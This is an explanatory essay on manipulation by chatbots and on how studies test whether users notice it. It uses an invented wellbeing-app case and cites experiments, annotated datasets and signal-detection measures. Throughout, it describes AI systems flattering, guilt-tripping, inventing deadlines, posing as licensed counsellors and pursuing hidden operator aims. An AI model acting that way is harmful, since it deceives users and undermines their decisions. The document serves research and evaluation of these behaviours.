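# Whether people notice manipulation by chatbots, and how the findings reach developers, policymakers and the public

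## What manipulation by a chatbot is, and what it means to notice it

Manipulation by a chatbot is influence that bypasses a user's reasoning, often by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. It has become a practical concern as people now ask large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, about money, health, work and loneliness. Most research has examined what the models produce or how much they can change people's opinions. Much less has examined whether people notice manipulation and whether noticing it helps them.

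In an invented case, Ruth has moved to a new city and pays for a wellbeing app with a chatbot. One evening she writes that she feels lonely and is thinking of cancelling the app and joining a walking group instead. The chatbot replies that she is more self-aware than most people, that someone so sensitive may find a crowd of strangers draining, and that it would be sad to throw away everything the two of them have built. It adds that the half-price offer on the yearly plan ends at midnight, though the offer has no end date. Ruth buys the yearly plan. She does not know that the app's company has instructed the chatbot to talk users out of cancelling.

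That instruction gives the chatbot a hidden aim, a goal it pursues without the user being told. The compliment, the discouraging remark about strangers, the guilt and the deadline are tactics, meaning single manipulative moves in a reply. Ruth shows recognition if she notices that the reply is manipulative, and resistance if she cancels anyway, even if she noticed nothing.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

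The company's chatbot could instead have told Ruth honestly that the company would like her to stay, and then shown her good evidence that people who keep using the app feel less lonely after six months. That would still be persuasion, which covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does, but Ruth could have weighed the evidence and rejected it if it was weak.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinction. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. A reply is manipulative under this definition if it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour; it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information;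 and it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process. Because the definition depends on what a reply is likely to do, the chatbot's answer would have been manipulative even if Ruth had cancelled.

They also admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Ruth's chatbot is a similar case, because some people do find groups draining and a neutral adviser might have mentioned it. El-Sayed and colleagues note that even sound arguments shade into manipulation when they use technical language the listener cannot follow.

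El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception, which means inducing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. The midnight deadline is deceptive. The line about everything the two of them have built influences Ruth through her feelings and may not give her any particular false belief, so a fact-checker would be little help against it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise users beyond what is true or good for them. A chatbot that called all of Ruth's plans splendid, including the walking group, would be sycophantic without steering her toward anything. When the praise makes her more willing to renew, it is also a manipulation tactic.

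The term "dark pattern" comes from interface design, where it refers to features such as hard-to-find opt-out buttons and menus that lead users into choices they might not otherwise make. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to ways of talking. The extension is natural, but conversations differ from web pages in ways that affect whether people notice manipulation. An auditor can find a badly placed button, which is the same for every visitor, but a chatbot can adjust its approach to each answer the user gives and, over a long conversation, move someone in steps too small to notice. El-Sayed and colleagues also point out that people review only a tiny fraction of these exchanges.

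### Process harm and outcome harm

If the app helps Ruth feel better by spring and she never regrets spending the money, has the chatbot harmed her?

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way the influence works, by bypassing or overriding the person's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm comes from the changed belief or decision, such as the wasted subscription and the walking group Ruth never joins. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. For example, someone may accept good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that manipulation always causes process harm, whereas outcome harm depends on whether the manipulation succeeds and whether the change is against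 the person's own interests.

Philosophers are less agreed that manipulation is always wrong. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a man who manipulates a friend out of going back to an abusive partner. Most people would approve on balance but still think honest means would have been better, which suggests that something is wrong with manipulation even when it helps. Sarah Buss argues, however, that a manipulated person still makes her own choice and so keeps her autonomy. Shlomo Cohen goes further and counts as manipulation many of the harmless things people do to make social life bearable, such as calming someone's insecurities. His argument is a good reason not to treat every warm phrase from a chatbot as harmful, but it is a much weaker defence of a company that uses warmth to keep a lonely customer paying.

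An evaluator can look for process harm in the transcript, but identifying outcome harm requires following up on what the person now believes, what she bought, and whether she was better or worse off. A change of mind alone doesn't prove either harm, because good reasons also change minds.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decision-making, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. On their view, an influence is manipulative only when people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

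If manipulation has to be hidden, then manipulation that somebody notices has already partly failed. Once Ruth sees what the chatbot is doing, she can weigh its attempt to influence her along with everything else she knows. Teaching people to notice manipulation would then protect them almost by definition, leaving little for an experiment to test.

But some familiar kinds of manipulation are not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which it describes as rather difficult not to notice. The account of manipulation as hidden influence could be revised to require only that the intention be hidden. This fits Ruth's case well, because she can read the sentence about throwing everything away but not the instruction behind it. It does not fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows what the teenager wants.

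Another defence is to accept that pressure Ruth recognises is not manipulation. If she knows that the chatbot is using her guilt to pressure her and gives in, then either the pressure was irresistible, which makes it coercion, or she could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. This is consistent, but it implies that a companion app that acts hurt when a user says goodbye stops being manipulative as soon as the user sees through the act, however well the act works.

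The philosopher Robert Noggle's definition covers both kinds of case. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet (a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation) and that manipulation tries to make them fall short. Such tricks lead people into faulty states of mind. His "Mistake Account" of 2025 adds pressure, which leads people to act against their own better judgement. If Ruth thought the guilt absurd but paid anyway, the chatbot would still have manipulated her on this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works through weakness of will.

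Researchers who study recognition have a good practical reason to say only that manipulation is *often* hidden, because this leaves open whether noticing it protects people, which they can then measure.

### Where the steering comes from

In Ruth's case the steering began with an instruction. A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see and that can include a sales target. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) sort the possible motives into five groups: making users dependent or keeping them engaged, favouring productivity over users' well-being, extracting personal data, commercial influence, and influence over users' beliefs. In their example, too, a lonely user asks for help, and a chatbot with an incentive to increase dependence presents itself as the only place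 to turn.

But a chatbot can talk like this without being told to. Developers train models partly on human judgements of which replies are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When people prefer replies that agree with them and sound confident, training produces more such replies. El-Sayed and colleagues warned in 2024, based on earlier studies, that this can promote sycophancy. Shi and colleagues cite more recent work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic and found them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability, as Ruth did that evening.

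Manipulation can have both origins at once. A company that tunes its model to maximise screen time has chosen that goal deliberately, even if no employee wrote an instruction about guilt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations of a digital platform and keeps whichever raise engagement. It could easily settle on methods that we would call manipulative in a person, but some philosophers would say that a system without intentions manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk offers a way around this problem by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which influence is exerted without regard to whether it shows people any reasons. Shi and colleagues judge manipulation by its observable effect on users rather than by intent, since outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer planned a behaviour. That seems the right choice for research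 on whether people notice manipulation, because users are also outsiders.

The origin of the steering still matters to a user trying to work out a chatbot's aim. If an operator gave an instruction, the user could discover it, and the operator could disclose it. If the habit came from training, there may be no stated aim to find, and "it is trying to keep me here" is at best a fair summary of what the training rewarded. Researchers who test whether people can detect a hidden aim therefore tend to write the aim themselves, as Akbulut and colleagues did at Google DeepMind, so that they know the right answer. As a result, their findings apply more directly to instructed steering than to steering that comes from training.

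### From a vague unease to saying no

"Noticing" can mean several things. Shi and colleagues distinguish noticing a cue from interpreting it and responding to it. Someone can miss the cue, see it and think it harmless, or see it and resist. It helps to divide this further, into four steps.

1. Sensing influence: Ruth feels that the reply is pushing her somewhere.
2. Naming the tactic: she can point to the sentence about what they have built and call it a guilt trip.
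3. Inferring the aim: she concludes that the reply serves to stop her cancelling.
4. Resisting: she does not end up where the chatbot was steering her.

People do not have to take these steps in order, and succeeding at one does not guarantee the next. Ruth might feel pushed but put it down to her own low mood. She might notice the flattery but take it for good manners. She might correctly identify the guilt trip but decide that the app is built to be affectionate, without seeing the connection to her subscription. She might work out everything and still renew because she feels guilty. Or she might suspect nothing and cancel because she is short of money that month.

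Some people start by guessing the chatbot's aim. A user who assumes that every company is after her money will guess the aim of Ruth's chatbot before reading its reply. She will be right in this case, but she will also distrust a chatbot that is giving her honest advice. A study that counted only her correct guesses would overstate how perceptive she is.

Researchers can't learn much from a single question such as "Was the chatbot manipulative?" People may answer yes because they have worked out the chatbot's sales target or because they dislike chatbots.

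### The persuasion knowledge model

The main theory of why noticing manipulation should matter comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what the audience knows. In their model, people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with those tactics. They use this knowledge to refine their opinions of the product and the seller.

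The model predicts that people process a message differently once they see it as an attempt to persuade. When Ruth reads that she is more self-aware than most, she may at first take it as a remark about herself, but once she suspects a sales pitch, she takes the same words as evidence about the app.

The theory is still in use, and Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, find that the original article has grown in importance. The evidence mostly supports the theory. The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge leads people to cope more actively and to judge the marketer less favourably, but that findings vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers and found that labelling content as sponsored raised recognition and resistance, and lowered people's opinion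 of the brand and the credibility of the message. Work on dark patterns in interfaces also supports the theory. According to Shi and colleagues, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that subtle patterns more than doubled sign-ups to a dubious service and often went unnoticed, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

This may not carry over well to chatbots. Shoppers have had a lifetime to learn what advertisements are for, but a chatbot explains a recipe, checks a cover letter and sells a yearly plan in the same friendly voice, and few users have had much practice in telling when one task has turned into another. When the steering comes from training, there is no salesperson whose motives they could guess. Ruth was also asking for help at the time, which makes it harder to think about the helper's motives.

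The model also predicts less than people sometimes assume. It predicts that Ruth will read the message differently once she recognises it as a pitch, but not that she will keep her money. She may still hand it over in response to a guilt trip, for example, even if she clearly sees it as one.

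## How to test whether people notice

To test whether people in Ruth's position notice what the chatbot is doing, a researcher has to decide what to show them, what to ask, whom to compare them with and how much to tell them beforehand. Each decision can change the result, so two studies may reach different conclusions about how perceptive people are even if both were done well.

### Written examples or a live conversation

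The cheapest method is to show people transcripts of finished conversations and ask them to judge each one. Everyone reads the same text, one person can judge dozens of transcripts in a sitting, and the chatbot never tries to manipulate the participants. Researchers need many judgements from each person because they can learn almost nothing from a single answer about how well that person tells manipulative conversations from ordinary ones.

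But unlike Ruth, someone reading her conversation is not lonely that evening and has no subscription to lose. The reader also knows that the task is to judge the chatbot, whereas Ruth was trying to get help. Transcript studies therefore come closer to measuring what people can notice when they are looking for manipulation.

In a live conversation, the participant is the target, and the chatbot can adapt to what she says. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people each pick an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. This method is realistic, but each person supplies only one conversation, and no two conversations are alike.

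The chatbot may also fail to follow the researcher's instructions, so a study that doesn't check could report that people failed to notice manipulation that never took place. Shen and colleagues checked by having people rate a small sample of conversations for how far the chatbot pursued a hidden aim. The average rating on a five-point scale was 4.54 when the chatbot had such an aim and 1.42 when it had none.

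A researcher with enough money can combine the two methods. Participants talk to the chatbot, answer questions about it, and then reread their transcript and mark any sentence that now seems manipulative. If they mark something they didn't mention in their answers, they could recognise it as manipulative but missed it at the time.

### What to ask, and in what order

An open question such as "What was the chatbot trying to do?" doesn't suggest an answer to the participant. If Ruth answers that it wanted to stop her cancelling, she worked that out herself. But people leave things out, and Ruth might have noticed the guilt trip and not thought it worth mentioning. Somebody also has to read the answers and decide which ones count as noticing, preferably without knowing which chatbot each person talked to.

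"Was the chatbot manipulative?" is easy to score, but it suggests manipulation to participants when the study is supposed to find out whether they think of it themselves. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, according to which people generally assume honesty because deception is rare. If the theory also holds for chatbots, participants aren't checking for manipulation until somebody asks them about it.

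The usual compromise is to ask the open question first and the direct one afterwards, without letting participants go back and change their answers. Shen and colleagues first asked participants to describe whether their view had shifted and why, and only later asked them to rate how manipulative the chatbot was. The rating question explained that manipulative meant having a hidden incentive, and the same set of questions asked whether the chatbot was pushing people toward a harmful decision. A high rating therefore shows what people conclude once someone has suggested the idea, and is weaker evidence that they noticed anything during the conversation.

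Neither question covers all four steps from sensing influence to resisting it. To test whether people can name a tactic, researchers can ask them to mark the sentence that uses it. To test whether people can identify the chatbot's aim, researchers can offer several plausible aims along with "nothing beyond answering my question", then compare the answers with guessing. They can measure resistance by what people end up believing or choosing, without asking about manipulation.

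### Ordinary conversations for comparison

To test whether people notice manipulation, a study needs a comparison group whose chatbot has no hidden aim. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people who call a chatbot manipulative have noticed manipulation or just distrust chatbots. For example, if 80 of 100 people call a manipulative chatbot manipulative, but 78 of 100 say the same about one that only answered their questions, their answers mostly show distrust of chatbots. Shen and colleagues randomly assigned people to six groups, and in two of them the chatbot had no hidden aim.

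The ordinary conversations should match the manipulative ones in topic, length and friendliness, so that manipulation is the main difference left to notice. If the manipulative chatbot is warm and the ordinary one is curt, participants can score well by flagging warmth.

Two collections of labelled conversations differ in how hard it is to tell the harmless examples from the manipulative ones. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) selected dialogues from film scripts that contained phrases typical of manipulative people or that a trained classifier had flagged. Even the dialogues that annotators later labelled harmless had met one of these criteria, which makes them hard to distinguish from the manipulative ones. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. They prompted the model to use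 a particular manipulation tactic in some conversations and simply to be helpful in others, which makes the two kinds easier to distinguish.

With a third kind of prompt, they told the model to persuade the user but not how to do it. Annotators judged 75% of these conversations manipulative. The best test of whether people can tell manipulation from honest persuasion includes an arm with honest persuasion. To create that arm, a researcher has to restrict the model to true and relevant reasons and check that it complied, because a model told only to be persuasive will often manipulate.

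### Stakes, consent and debriefing

People in a study may pay less attention when nothing depends on their choice, or they may be more suspicious than usual because they know they are in a study. Real stakes help with the first problem. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book to keep and could take a dollar instead. With hypothetical stakes, researchers can study decisions about illness or debt that they could not ethically steer in real life. Shen and colleagues kept to milder topics for ethical reasons and acknowledge that manipulation may work differently when more is at stake.

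Getting consent is difficult because telling participants that a chatbot is manipulative also warns them. The common solution is authorised deception, in which participants agree in advance that the researchers will withhold something. Shen and colleagues told people that they would be talking to an AI system, that "we will not describe all study details up front", and that they would get an explanation at the end. Even this may make some people wary, which is another reason to give the same form to participants in the arms without manipulation.

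Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study concealed and why. It has to come after every question about whether they noticed the manipulation, since people who have just learned the chatbot's aim will easily believe they had seen it all along. In a good debriefing, researchers name the aim, correct any false claims the chatbot made and remind participants that they can withdraw their data. In the study by Shen and colleagues, participants learned the hidden aim, judged how wrong it was and received a full explanation of the conditions.

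Participants did not rate their original belief again after the debriefing. Someone who became more confident in risky investments may have stayed confident even after learning that the chatbot was meant to have that effect. A second rating would take only a few seconds and would show whether the explanation undid the change, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by simulating the user, as Contro and colleagues did. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also simulated users, so that no real person would be manipulated in its 13,000 test dialogues. Such studies can show how models behave, but a simulated user's suspicions are poor evidence about what people notice.

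### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

Signal detection theory is a way of separating two things that both affect how often people say "manipulative": how well they can tell the difference, and how readily they say it. It starts from two proportions, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines in much the same way for other kinds of judgement:

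- Hit rate: H = manipulative conversations flagged ÷ all manipulative conversations
- False-alarm rate: F = ordinary conversations flagged ÷ all ordinary conversations

The theory assumes that every conversation arouses some suspicion. The amount follows a bell curve for both ordinary and manipulative conversations, with the same spread but a higher average for manipulative ones. People flag any conversation that arouses more suspicion than their personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

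- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people flag both kinds of conversation equally often. A positive c means they are reluctant to flag anything, and a negative c means they flag freely.

In a hypothetical example, people take a lesson that teaches them about manipulative tactics before they encounter them, which researchers call inoculation. Before the lesson, they flag 60 of 100 manipulative conversations and 20 of 100 ordinary ones. Afterwards, they flag 80 of the manipulative conversations and 42 of the ordinary ones.

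| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.20 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.32 |

People caught a third more manipulation after the lesson, and a press release could truthfully say so, but false alarms more than doubled and d′ fell slightly. The lesson made people more suspicious of everything and no better at telling what was manipulative from what wasn't. That fall in d′ is not evidence of harm, because with 100 independent judgements of each kind, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.19.

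By the same reasoning, people who miss most manipulation may still be able to distinguish it from ordinary conversation. If they flag 20 of 100 manipulative conversations and 2 of 100 ordinary ones, they miss 80% of the manipulation, but their d′ is about 1.21. They discriminate slightly better than the people in the table but need more evidence before they flag a conversation.

Some common summary scores don't show this distinction. The F1 score, which computer scientists often use, combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct, but leaves out how many ordinary conversations people correctly leave unflagged. In the invented example, F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.72, so a researcher who reported only that score would conclude that the lesson worked.

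F1 and d′ gave different results in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), which tested aids meant to help readers spot biased language in the news. Participants' average d′ was 1.08. One aid highlighted examples of biased wording, and another was a gauge of how much bias there was. Both improved F1, but only the highlights improved d′. With the highlights, the hit rate rose from 0.25 to 0.37, and the share of flags that were right rose from 0.77 to 0.82. A successful lesson about manipulation should also raise both the hit rate and the share of correct flags.

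If a participant flags all ten of her manipulative conversations, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones, avoided this problem by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. That correction would turn ten out of ten into 10.5 out of 11, or about 0.95. The same study measured bias with β instead of c. The natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′.

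In a live study with one conversation per person, H and F come from different people, so d′ describes the whole group. If some participants are trusting and others suspect everything, the pooled d′ will usually understate how well a typical person discriminates. d′ also assumes two equally wide bell curves, which may be wrong. A rating from "not at all" to "extremely" manipulative is more useful than a yes or no, because the researcher can calculate H and F at every cut-off and see whether people discriminate well at all of them.

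### When manipulation is rare

Most experiments show people manipulative and ordinary conversations in similar numbers. Outside the laboratory the mix may be very different, and this affects how far anyone can trust a flag. If p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, the share of flags that are right is:

p × H ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

If 5% of conversations are manipulative, then out of 1,000 conversations, 50 are manipulative and 950 are ordinary. Before the invented lesson, people flag 30 of the manipulative conversations and 190 of the ordinary ones, so about 14% of their flags (30 of 220) are correct. After the lesson, they flag 40 of the manipulative conversations and 399 of the ordinary ones, and the share of correct flags falls to about 9%. They catch ten more manipulative conversations but also wrongly flag 209 more ordinary ones.

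Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on what Ruth does after a flag. If she only pauses and rereads the offer, a false alarm wastes a minute of her time. If she stops believing a chatbot that is correctly telling her to see a doctor, a false alarm could do her much more harm.

The 5% rate should not be treated as a fact about chatbots, because rates vary between products. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. On average, 37.4% of replies from five apps were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% to 59%, while a sixth app produced none. At a rate of 37.4%, about 64% of the same people's flags would be correct before the lesson and 53% after it. But the 37.4% rate comes from one tense moment in one kind of product, so it should not be applied to other exchanges, such as requests for recipes.

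Automatic detectors can also raise many false alarms. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to search film dialogues for manipulation, then checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 of them manipulative. Contro and colleagues warn that their detectors would raise too many false alarms if a company used them to monitor large numbers of conversations.

### Who decides which conversations are manipulative

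So far we have assumed that the researcher knows which conversations were manipulative. In practice she has to label them, based on the instructions she gave the chatbot or the judgments of people who read the conversations. Each method has a serious weakness, and the human judges do not agree with one another very well.

Wang and colleagues assigned three students to each film dialogue and asked them whether it contained manipulation. The students' answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, or 73%. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used five student annotators per dialogue and obtained a lower kappa of 0.429. Its annotators agreed more readily about harmless dialogues than about manipulative ones.

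Contro and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 100 chatbot conversations. For manipulation in general, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. For single tactics, it ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure to 0.17 for negging, which means making someone feel bad about themselves so that they comply to feel better. For guilt-tripping, the tactic that worked on Ruth, it was only 0.23. The annotators had first passed a test on the definitions, so ordinary users would probably agree even less.

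The same annotators score 0.80 for manipulation in general on another measure, Gwet's AC1. The gap arises because most of the conversations were manipulative. If two judges each flag 90 of 100 conversations and agree about 88, alpha is about 0.34, because it makes a large allowance for agreement by luck when both people flag nearly everything. AC1 makes a much smaller allowance and is about 0.85. A study that reports only one of these figures should at least add the raw percentage of agreement.

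Agreement between raters also depends on what they are asked to judge. When Shen and colleagues had two annotators rate a small sample, alpha was 0.80 for whether the chatbot pursued a hidden aim, 0.61 for how manipulative it was and 0.47 for which tactic it used. The first two figures rest on only 17 conversations, but the order is plausible. Agreement was higher in the study of companion-app goodbyes, with alphas between 0.91 and 1.00 for each app. Its raters looked for a short list of tactics in single replies, and the researchers analysed only the replies on which both raters agreed.

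Dropping disputed cases from a test makes the answer key clearer, but it also makes the test easier. A researcher who used only the 2,915 film dialogues on which trained readers were unanimous would leave out the 1,085 on which they disagreed, and her participants would seem better at noticing manipulation than they are.

Judges also have their own criteria, which can shift. Annotators for Wang and colleagues reported that they became oversensitive during long sessions and began to see manipulation in more of the dialogues, much like the people after the invented lesson. In *CogManip*, some annotators used far more of the scoring scale than others, so Yue and colleagues had to standardise each person's scores before comparing them with an AI judge's, and the correlation was still only 0.459. The AI judge had been instructed to count even subtle steering and not to give a zero lightly, which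 builds a low criterion for manipulation into the answer key.

Researchers can avoid these disagreements by using the chatbots' instructions as the answer key. The researcher knows that she told one chatbot to sell the yearly plan and the other simply to help. But the chatbots may not have done what she asked. In a study by Contro and colleagues, annotators saw manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the prompt demanded it and in 10% of those where the prompt asked the model to be helpful. In the other 16% of the conversations where the prompt demanded manipulation, the model may not have manipulated anyone, or the annotators may have missed it, and it's impossible to tell which from their answers alone.

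The persuasion prompts cause more trouble, because the annotators' score depends on how those conversations are classified. If only the helpful conversations count as ordinary, the annotators' d′ is about 2.3. If the persuasion conversations also count as ordinary, on the grounds that nobody told the model to manipulate, the false-alarm rate rises to about 42% and d′ falls to about 1.2, even though the annotators' answers are the same.

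An answer key made by judges has a different flaw, because it assumes that careful readers can see manipulation. Judges would label a perfectly disguised sales pitch an ordinary conversation, and participants who missed it would be scored as correct. Yue and colleagues tried to get around this by showing their judges the model's written reasoning, which users never see. This probably helps judges catch more hidden strategy, but they may also mark a conversation as manipulative when a user could not have known from the visible text.

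For studies of hidden aims, the chatbot's instructions make the better main answer key, with human judges checking whether the chatbot followed them. For studies of tactics, there is no good alternative to human judges, since a chatbot told to flatter users may also try to make them feel guilty. In both cases, researchers should publish the results for disputed conversations separately instead of discarding them.

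### A checklist for claims that "people cannot tell"

1. **Were the participants targets or readers?** Failing to spot manipulation in a transcript, when looking for it, is a more serious failure than missing it while asking for help.
2. **What was the exact question, and what came before it?** "Few people mentioned it" and "few people said yes when asked" are different findings.
3. **Which step did people fail at?** Someone who cannot name a tactic may still have felt pushed or guessed the aim.
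4. **How often did people flag ordinary conversations?** If the study had none, it cannot show whether people could tell.
5. **Is d′ close to zero, or is only the hit rate low?** A low hit rate with hardly any false alarms points to caution.
6. **How wide is the margin of error?** With 100 judgements of each kind, a d′ of 0.2 is compatible with no ability at all and with a d′ of more than 0.5. "No significant difference" in a small study is not proof that people were guessing.
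7. **Where did the answer key come from?** Look for a check that the chatbot did what its instructions said, and for how often the judges agreed. Participants can hardly do well against a key that the judges themselves dispute.
8. **Did anything depend on the answer?** People who are clicking through a hypothetical purchase may not be trying very hard.
9. **What share of the conversations was manipulative?** A claim about how often people's suspicions are right applies only to a similar mix.

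## What people notice when shown examples

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people and showed them finished replies containing 11 kinds of manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* covers only the goodbye at the end of a chat, but its experiments involved more than 3,000 people and recorded what some of them did as well as what they thought.

### Eleven pairs of replies

Shi and colleagues based their examples on documented behaviour. They started with a list of manipulative patterns from earlier research, checked it against 482 reports in two public databases of AI incidents, and added patterns that were missing. For each of the final 11 patterns, they prepared a short scenario with two replies, one manipulative and one neutral.

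In video interviews lasting 60 to 90 minutes, participants compared the replies, said which they preferred and discussed whether they found anything manipulative. The recruitment advertisement didn't mention manipulation, but the interviewers asked about it directly. Recognition varied widely, as the counts for six of the patterns show.

| Pattern | Scenario | Recognised by (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
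| Simulated intimacy | A chatbot playing a Disney princess turns sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Brand favouritism | A chatbot recommends particular Amazon products for better sleep | 31 |
| Simulated authority | A chatbot poses as a licensed counsellor, complete with licence number | 29 |
| Interaction padding | A programmer asks about one small bug and gets a long-winded answer | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | A user asks for an honest guess at their IQ and hears that they are in the top 1–2% | 17 |
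| Undisclosed training sources | A chatbot summarises a paywalled article | 15 |

On average, participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%, and individual scores ranged from 2 to 11. But in their analysis of which replies people preferred, Shi and colleagues also count 310 cases in which participants recognised the manipulation. That would be 82.9% of the 374 judgements (34 people each judging 11 pairs).

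The counts for single patterns support the lower figure. Participants recognised the six patterns in the table in 142 of 204 cases, or 70%. To reach 310, they would have had to recognise the other five in 168 of 170 cases, whereas an average of 7.5 requires only about 113. The interviews contain more than the two misses that 310 would allow. Several people accepted a chatbot's enthusiasm for a user's risky decision to stop taking medication, and another didn't call a chatbot's prying personal questions manipulative.

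The 310 seems to come from a more generous count, which includes 25 people who recognised the flattery and 19 who recognised the undisclosed sources, compared with 17 and 15 in the table. The paper doesn't explain why the counts differ. For flattery, the table's count is half the participants and the higher count is almost three-quarters. The 68% is therefore the better figure to quote, and the result for flattery is uncertain.

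### How far the counts can be trusted

Even the 68% depends heavily on which examples the researchers chose. Each pattern appeared in only one scenario, so a high count may reflect the scenario more than the pattern. The three patterns people recognised most often also had blatant examples. Many of the 31 people who objected to the Amazon products might not have noticed the promotion if the chatbot had given sound advice about sleep and slipped in one brand name.

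With only 34 participants, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval runs from about 77% to 97% for brand favouritism and from about 34% to 66% for flattery. The gap between those two is too large to be due to chance, but the order of padding, flattery and undisclosed sources could easily change with another 34 people.

Undisclosed training sources are an odd example of manipulation. A chatbot that summarises a paywalled article may be wronging the publisher, but it isn't obviously steering the reader. The people who saw no manipulation there may have understood the reply but disagreed with the researchers' label.

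The format also gave participants a lot of help. They saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, whereas Ruth never sees a version of her chatbot that wishes her luck with the walking group. They also had an interviewer asking them about manipulation, and nothing of their own at stake. The low counts are therefore more informative than the high ones. If about half of these regular users didn't object to flattery even with a flattery-free reply beside it, people who receive the compliment themselves probably won't object more often.

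Each scenario showed a short exchange with an unfamiliar chatbot, but someone who has used the same app for months might notice that its tone changes whenever she mentions cancelling. The counts also cover only the manipulative replies, so they don't measure how readily the same people would flag harmless ones.

### What gave the manipulation away

Participants mostly noticed when a chatbot did something they thought no chatbot should do, such as talking to a child about sex, claiming to have a counsellor's licence it had made up, or asking intimate questions unprompted. They were also quick to object when a reply appeared to serve somebody's agenda, as with the product links or a politically slanted answer about an election.

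Irritation also helped people notice manipulation. The programmer's long-winded answer annoyed people who wanted their bug fixed, and one participant called it "just wasting my time". Irritation is a useful warning sign but not a very reliable one, because plenty of manipulation is quick and pleasant.

Some people drew on their own experience with chatbots. One participant spotted invented academic references because ChatGPT had often given her links that didn't match their content. Another was suspicious of the sleep products because a chatbot had once answered a request for product advice with what seemed like random Amazon links. Both recognised a particular trick they had met before, but this doesn't prove that experience makes people better at noticing manipulation in general.

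Most of these remarks concern the first two of the four steps from sensing influence to resisting it. Participants felt that something was wrong, or could point to the sentence that bothered them. A few also inferred an aim, like the participant who said that a constantly agreeable chatbot was "echoing your view so you stay engaged".

One participant also took some of these steps without the others. They dismissed the flattering reply as having no real explanation in it. They said the chatbot's unprompted personal question had crossed a line and made them uncomfortable, but did not call it manipulative.

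### Why other replies passed as ordinary help

In many cases, people missed the manipulation because they expect chatbots to be friendly, thorough and agreeable. They saw nothing unusual in a reply that was all three to excess. One participant described the chatbot's support for stopping medication as "heart-warming". Others took the long-winded answer as a sign of care.

Praise is also hard to check. Cheng (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. The paper points out that personal questions have no correct answer, so a user or developer has nothing to judge a single reply against. If somebody writes that they think they did something wrong, the chatbot can contradict them and still be sycophantic, by assuring them that they didn't. A person would need to see the chatbot's replies to many people in similar situations to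 know whether it ever answers differently.

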